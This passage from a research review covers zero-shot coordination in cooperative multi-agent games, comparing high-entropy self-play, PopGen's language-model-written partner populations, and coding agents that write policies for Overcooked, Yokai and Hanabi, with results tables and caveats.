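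The entropy coefficient also has to fit the other training settings. One of these, λ, controls how much training relies on the critic's estimates instead of the rewards the agents received. At an entropy coefficient of 0.05, the two-player cross-play score was 24.48 with λ = 0.9 but only 16.18 with λ = 0.8, which relies more on the critic. A slight overestimate of one convention's value by the critic can push the agents towards that convention. With λ = 1, both the self-play and cross-play scores fell to 14.96.

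### Overcooked, Yokai and other tests

In Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues trained 48 runs at each of a wide range of entropy coefficients. The earlier studies they knew of had used coefficients of at most 0.1, but the greedy policies' cross-play return could keep improving as the coefficient increased to 0.50. Self-play also improved in some kitchens. High entropy may have helped partly by exposing the agents to more varied situations, since Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliar situations caused much of the cross-play failure they measured in Overcooked.

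The method did badly in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players keep track of hidden cards that move around. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) introduced the game as a test because agents from separate runs already played almost perfectly together in Hanabi. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between agents trained together and agents from separate runs only with entropy coefficients so high that the agents no longer learned to play effectively. Making the policies greedy did not fix this.

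Lower coefficients still helped. Chirra and colleagues list these scores for the version with nine cards and a memory aid:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IPPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High-entropy IPPO | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |

High entropy closed about 40% of the gap without lowering the self-play score. Other-Play scored slightly higher in cross-play, but without the memory aid it scored zero even in self-play. The strongest policies written by language models have since reached about 7 in cross-play with or without the aid.

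Benintendi and colleagues, who include two members of Forkel's team, tested high entropy in three more environments. In the first, two agents have to pick the same one of five cards. Self-play agents always matched their training partner but did no better than chance with agents from other runs, and no entropy coefficient up to 100,000 changed that. This is expected, because the cards are interchangeable and these agents received no information about each other. Benintendi and colleagues' own method, MATE, combines Other-Play with a view of which card the partner is paying attention to, and its agents matched 82% of the time across runs. The comparison shows that removing arbitrary conventions is not enough when agents also need a signal to agree on a choice, but MATE had a channel of communication that the self-play agents lacked.

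High entropy improved both self-play and cross-play scores in a grid game where two agents have to collect apples together, but it did not completely close the gap between them. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen, it raised the average cross-play return from 104 to 125, compared with 132 for MATE. The difference between high entropy and MATE is smaller than the uncertainty in the high-entropy result.

### One random policy or several strategies

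A high-entropy policy may use many different actions, but like the coin toss in the corridor, it does not contain a set of different strategies. In the three-action game with α = 1.2, the agents choose one of the first two actions 56% of the time. They don't coordinate these choices, so when both agents choose from those two actions, they earn 0 on average.

Repeated runs do not supply the missing strategies either. Above the threshold, twenty runs all produce the same policy, and making that policy greedy also removes most of its randomness. A cooperator trained with this population would have only one convention to learn.

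Lauffer and colleagues trained five self-play agents with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and five with 0.05, then paired them with one another and with agents trained by other methods. In the Cramped Room and Forced Coordination kitchens, the high-entropy agents generally worked well together but often scored close to zero with agents trained by other methods.

Some of those other agents had learned to sabotage unfamiliar partners, so a low score with them doesn't prove the high-entropy agents were inflexible. Pairing the two groups of self-play agents gives clearer evidence because neither group's training rewarded sabotage. In Forced Coordination, the agents trained at 0.01 were completely incompatible with those trained at 0.05. In the same setting, agents trained with Rational Policy Gradient did almost perfectly with any partner when their job was to pick up the onions the partner passed,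 because they could adapt to different ways of passing them.

The high-entropy agents may have done poorly with one another in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit because an entropy coefficient of 0.05 is too low for Overcooked, as Forkel and colleagues' results suggest. A higher coefficient could help separate runs agree, but the agents still would not learn the conventions of partners who trained differently.

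## Partners and policies written by language models

Two studies from late 2026 apply language models to this problem. *PopGen* uses a language model to invent varied partners, then trains a cooperator with them. Chirra and colleagues instead ask models to write policies that will work with unfamiliar partners, without giving them any to practise with.

### Describing partners in words

To avoid counting different routes around a kitchen as different strategies, *PopGen* compares descriptions of behaviour instead of recorded movements. A language model reads an account of the game and writes short descriptions of how someone might play it. A second model turns each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If eₖ is the embedding of description k, scaled to length 1, the diversity of K descriptions is their average distance:

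D = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ √( 2(1 − eₖ · eₗ) )

The sum runs over all pairs. Two identical descriptions have a product eₖ · eₗ of 1 and a distance of 0, while two embeddings at right angles have a product of 0 and a distance of 1.41.

This measure also counts superficial differences. It gives a nonzero distance between "strolls to the north landmark" and "races to the north landmark", although a partner should respond to both by going north.

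Descriptions can also be far apart because some are nonsense. The method therefore has the model write about twice as many descriptions as needed, each with an estimated probability, which encourages it to include less typical ones. The model then condenses them into the best set. A stronger model graded the results for realism, relevance and specificity, with up to 5 points for each. Sets of 30 descriptions scored 12.7 out of 15 with this filter and 12.0 without it, with a diversity of 0.73 in both cases. Asking for one description at a time raised the score to 14.5 but lowered diversity to 0.45.

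The language model then writes a program for each description. To check that the program matches, the method runs it with a fixed partner and gives screenshots and game records to a model that can interpret images, which classifies each episode as fitting the description or not. If too few episodes fit, another model diagnoses the problem and the original language model rewrites the program, up to five attempts in all. In starting situations not used in the rewriting, the share of matching episodes rose from 57% for the first attempt to 66% for the best one. About a third of the episodes still did not match, so the populations were probably less faithful to their descriptions than the diversity score implies.

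Training partners on a reward function written by the model worked less well. Only 43% of those partners' episodes matched, and each partner took about 48 minutes to produce instead of 8 seconds. Cooperators trained with the programs also scored higher in all four test games.

### Returns with scripted strangers

In the first game, two agents earn 2 points for meeting at one of four landmarks. In the second, they collect food that may be too heavy for one agent. In the third, they can catch rabbits alone for 0.5 points or stags together for 2. The fourth is Overcooked in a large kitchen, with rewards for intermediate steps as well as deliveries.

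The researchers compared *PopGen* with four other ways of building a population: finished self-play agents, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) and CoMeDi. Each population had four partners, except that FCP had three checkpoints from each of four runs. The test partners were four scripted agents per game, which people had specified without a language model. The table gives the average return over the test partners, with the return from each cooperator's worst partner in brackets:

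| Population | Landmarks | Foraging | Rabbits and stags | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PopGen* | 1.70 (1.41) | 0.87 (0.76) | 1.59 (1.33) | 120.9 (31.2) |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 (1.40) | 0.59 (0.49) | 1.02 (0.64) | 86.3 (11.2) |
| MEP | 1.45 (0.62) | 0.72 (0.68) | 1.30 (0.98) | 33.8 (2.3) |
| FCP | 0.93 (0.00) | 0.80 (0.73) | 1.27 (1.07) | 40.5 (0.0) |
| Self-play | 1.01 (0.00) | 0.81 (0.71) | 1.21 (1.04) | 63.4 (0.0) |

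Training with the model-written partners produced the best cooperator in every column. The lead is clearest in the game with rabbits and stags, but in the landmark game the worst-case lead over CoMeDi is only 0.01.

In Overcooked, the worst-case return of 31.2 has a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs, so some runs must have come close to zero. Most of *PopGen*'s lead in average return comes from one test partner, which fills the pots and starts them cooking. With that partner, the *PopGen* cooperator scored 341 and CoMeDi's scored 81. Over the other three partners, CoMeDi's cooperator averaged 88 and *PopGen*'s averaged 47.

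CoMeDi scored lower than self-play in foraging (0.59 against 0.81), even though its population was designed to include clashing conventions. Unfamiliar partners cannot be the main reason, because its cooperator scored only 0.48 with its training partners. Those partners may have been hard to work with, or the cooperator may have learned too little from imitating recordings of them, but the study does not separate these explanations.

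The self-play and FCP populations were weak baselines in Overcooked. Serving soup rounded to 0% of the recorded steps for each of the 20 self-play agents. These agents had learned to collect the intermediate rewards for handling onions, so cooperators trained with them had hardly any experience of a partner who serves soup. FCP also used only four training runs, far fewer than in the original FCP study.

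The landmark game shows how a small population can miss conventions by chance. Each self-play agent favoured one of four landmarks. Sets of four agents covered 2.8 landmarks on average, compared with about 2.7 if each agent's landmark were picked at random. In one of the five sets, all four agents favoured the same landmark.

The researchers also varied the number of distinct behaviours in an Overcooked population of eight, filling the remaining places with copies. With one or two behaviours, every cooperator failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-case return averaged as much as 39. This supports training with several kinds of partner, but it is weaker evidence for the text measure because the number of behaviours and the distance between their descriptions rose together.

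### Coding agents with no partners

Chirra and colleagues gave each language model a *coding harness*, software that lets it edit files, run programs and read the results. The model received the rules of a game and a policy template, then had up to two hours to write a policy, play it against itself and revise it. It had no access to the internet or the game's source code. The finished policy was a program that chose actions from its own observations and memory, without calling the language model.

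The instructions set the goal as a high return with independently written partners and described self-play only as a check on basic competence. The model itself had to judge which version would work best with an unfamiliar partner.

The researchers ran each model six times, each time in a new session and an empty workspace, with no access to the programs or results of other runs. They worded the instructions differently for each run so that identical prompts could not lead the runs to the same arbitrary convention. They then paired the resulting programs.

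The models were not given a population of partners, but they could write their own for testing. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote partners that interpreted its signals in different ways and found that some could not interpret the signals at all. It then added a rule to switch to another signal if the partner seemed unable to interpret the first.

### Results in OvercookedV2 and Yokai

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that familiarity with more situations would not be enough to do well. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, but only one cook can see which recipe is wanted. The six kitchens are of three kinds. In the *demonstration* kitchens, the informed cook can show the recipe by starting to cook it. In the *button* kitchens, pressing a button displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. In the *test-time* kitchens, the cooks have to work out a code while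 they play.

Each cell with two numbers gives the self-play return followed by the cross-play return:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Best baseline in cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Button, simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
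| Button, ring | 164 / −12 | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

Both models beat every baseline, including Other-Play, FCP and MEP, in cross-play in every kitchen. In the button kitchens they earned slightly less reward in self-play than ordinary agents did, probably because they gave up some reward to send a message that any partner could read. Agents trained together can agree on a private message without losing any.

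In the nine-card version of Yokai with a memory aid, GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0 in both. Without the aid, their cross-play scores were 6.5 and 6.9, respectively. With 16 cards, both scored 8.0 in cross-play, while ordinary IPPO scored zero even in self-play. Less capable models did much worse; GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, scored 0.7 in cross-play with nine cards and the aid.

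Programs written by different models also worked together. In every OvercookedV2 and Yokai setting where Chirra and colleagues tested these mixed pairs, they outscored agents from separate runs of the best baseline in cross-play. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which come from different companies, generally made the best pair.

### The Hanabi shortfall and a hybrid

In two-player Hanabi, the coding agents' programs scored 19 to 22 in self-play, compared with 24 to 25 for trained networks. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write explicit rules for inferring hidden cards from a long history of play, while a network with memory can learn to make these inferences over billions of steps.

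The programs did better with outside partners. One set of test partners was two bots trained on records of human games. Another bot followed the H-group conventions, a written system that many Hanabi players use. In some runs, the coding agents received a description of the basic conventions.

| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
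| High-entropy IPPO | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid guided by GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High-entropy agents from different runs coordinated almost perfectly with each other but scored less than half as much with the bots trained on human games. Good cross-play between runs of one method can therefore be a poor predictor of how well the method will do with other partners.

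The hybrid trains a network by high-entropy self-play while encouraging it to copy a program that follows the conventions. It minimises

L_SP − λ E[ log π(a_code | τ) ]

L_SP is the ordinary self-play loss, a_code is the action that the program would take after history τ, and λ is 0.2. The second term is smallest when the network gives the program's action a high probability. This term favours human conventions over equally good alternatives, which self-play alone does not do. The hybrid nearly matched the strongest methods in self-play and cross-play and scored highest with both kinds of bot. Its average score with the H-group bot was higher than the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

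### Why the programs agree

The models have learned from much of the same text, so they may share ideas about what a signal naturally means. But similar knowledge did not make slightly older models agree. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on small games. One was the cat-and-dog game with a 5-point penalty for showing Bob the pet, so Alice can either show it and guarantee a total of 5, or signal with a light and hope for 10.

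Programs that the models wrote in a single attempt scored an average of 9.8 when paired with themselves, 2.4 with another program by the same model and −0.5 with programs by other models. Programs from different runs of Gemini 3 Pro always agreed, but those from Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5 with each other. Many programs used one of two natural-seeming codes. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which pairs "cat" with "on". Others treated the light as a binary digit, with off as 0 and on as 1, which pairs "cat" with "off".

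Shared associations can help programs written by different language models coordinate when there is only one obvious choice. In a small card game, the first player can use actions A and C to tell a partner which of two cards, 1 or 2, they hold. In one version, two codes were equally good and a safe option was worth 8 points. The programs settled on A for 1 and C for 2, and averaged 9.5 points with other models' programs. In another version, only the reverse code could earn the full 10 points. Some programs still matched the letters and numbers in order, and the average with other models' programs fell to 6.5.

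Hayler and colleagues had also told the models to aim for high cross-play returns, so stating the goal was not enough for those models. Adding a short set of principles, mainly to avoid arbitrary conventions and role assignments, raised the cat-and-dog average across models to 4.5. The principles did little for policies written as code in most of the other games. In a ten-round signalling game, they made models that chose each action directly play too safely. GPT-5.2's average fell from 83 to 50 because it took the safe option every round instead of establishing a signalling code.

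The instructions in the later study similarly tell the model not to assume that partners share its strategy, roles or conventions. Chirra and colleagues tested how much the goal matters by asking the same models to maximise self-play return rather than cross-play return. The more capable models then wrote programs with higher self-play returns but a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. With the cross-play goal, the more capable models also achieved higher cross-play returns. Shared training data cannot explain this difference, because the models were the same under both goals. However, the test also changed the rule for choosing the final program, so it measures the combined effect of both changes.

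Knowledge of the benchmark is another possible cause. When Chirra and colleagues quizzed the models about OvercookedV2, none could draw a kitchen exactly. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six kitchens, while GPT-6 Astra named none and scored zero on questions about the coordination problems they pose. Yet GPT-6 Astra's programs did about as well as Claude Fable 5.1's. GPT-6 Astra is therefore unlikely to have simply recalled solutions, although a model can use something it has read without being able to name the source.

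Results from two new kitchens are stronger evidence because the models could not have memorised the layouts, though they could still use general knowledge of cooking games and of research on coordination. In the first kitchen, GPT-6 Astra scored 74 in self-play and 66 in cross-play, while agents trained with ordinary self-play scored 90 and 31. In the second, GPT-6 Astra scored 81 in self-play and 77 in cross-play, while the agents trained with ordinary self-play scored 80 and 36.

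Some of the agreement comes from the tasks. In the demonstration kitchens, a program can check the first ingredient in the pot and fetch more of the same without any prior agreement. The test-time kitchens require a program to adapt to its partner. One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs assigns probabilities to 17 explanations of what its partner's position and direction might mean, including that they mean nothing, and updates them after each delivery. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs records how the partner responded to each signal and reuses the signals that worked. The high cross-play returns in these kitchens suggest that such rules are effective, but the researchers did not remove them to measure their contribution.

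Repeated revision also raised cross-play returns in the simple demonstration kitchen. Compared with programs written in one attempt, GPT-6 Astra's return rose from 151 to 191 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 88 to 174. Even without revision, GPT-6 Astra's programs beat the strongest trained baseline in nine of ten settings, so much of the progress since the earlier study must come from better models.

Newer models are not always better at these tasks. When Hayler and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol choose Alice's action directly, it showed Bob the pet at most 11% of the time, compared with about 75% for the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 never showed the pet at first, but did so 74% of the time when it was allowed to reason for longer. In the simple button kitchen, which also offers a clear message for 5 points, the programs GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a single attempt scored 130 in both self-play and cross-play.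 Running the newest coding agents on the earlier set of small games would show whether writing and testing a whole program avoids these mistakes, but neither study did this.

### Artificial partners and people

Scripted partners are useful for finding specific weaknesses. If a partner only serves soup and the cooperator never fetches an onion, the cause of the failure is obvious, and anyone can repeat the test. The average over four such partners is harder to interpret because nobody knows how often people play like each of them. The scripts in *PopGen*'s Overcooked test also never take over a neglected job, as a person might after seeing that the pots were still empty.

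Partners written by a language model reflect the model's assumptions about how people behave. A language model also filters the descriptions for realism, and the study did not compare them with records of human play. The researchers say a human study is still necessary.

The Hanabi bots are closer to people because they reflect human games or conventions, but the policy that works best still depends on the bot. Giving Claude Fable 5.1 the written conventions raised its score with the H-group bot by more than 5 points but lowered its score with the bots trained on human games by about 1. In Yokai, the model scored 6.9 in cross-play without the memory aid, more than the 5.7 that pairs of people averaged in 25 games. This shows that it is skilled at the game, but does not show that it can play well with those people. Chirra and colleagues did not test their programs with human partners, and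 they warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.
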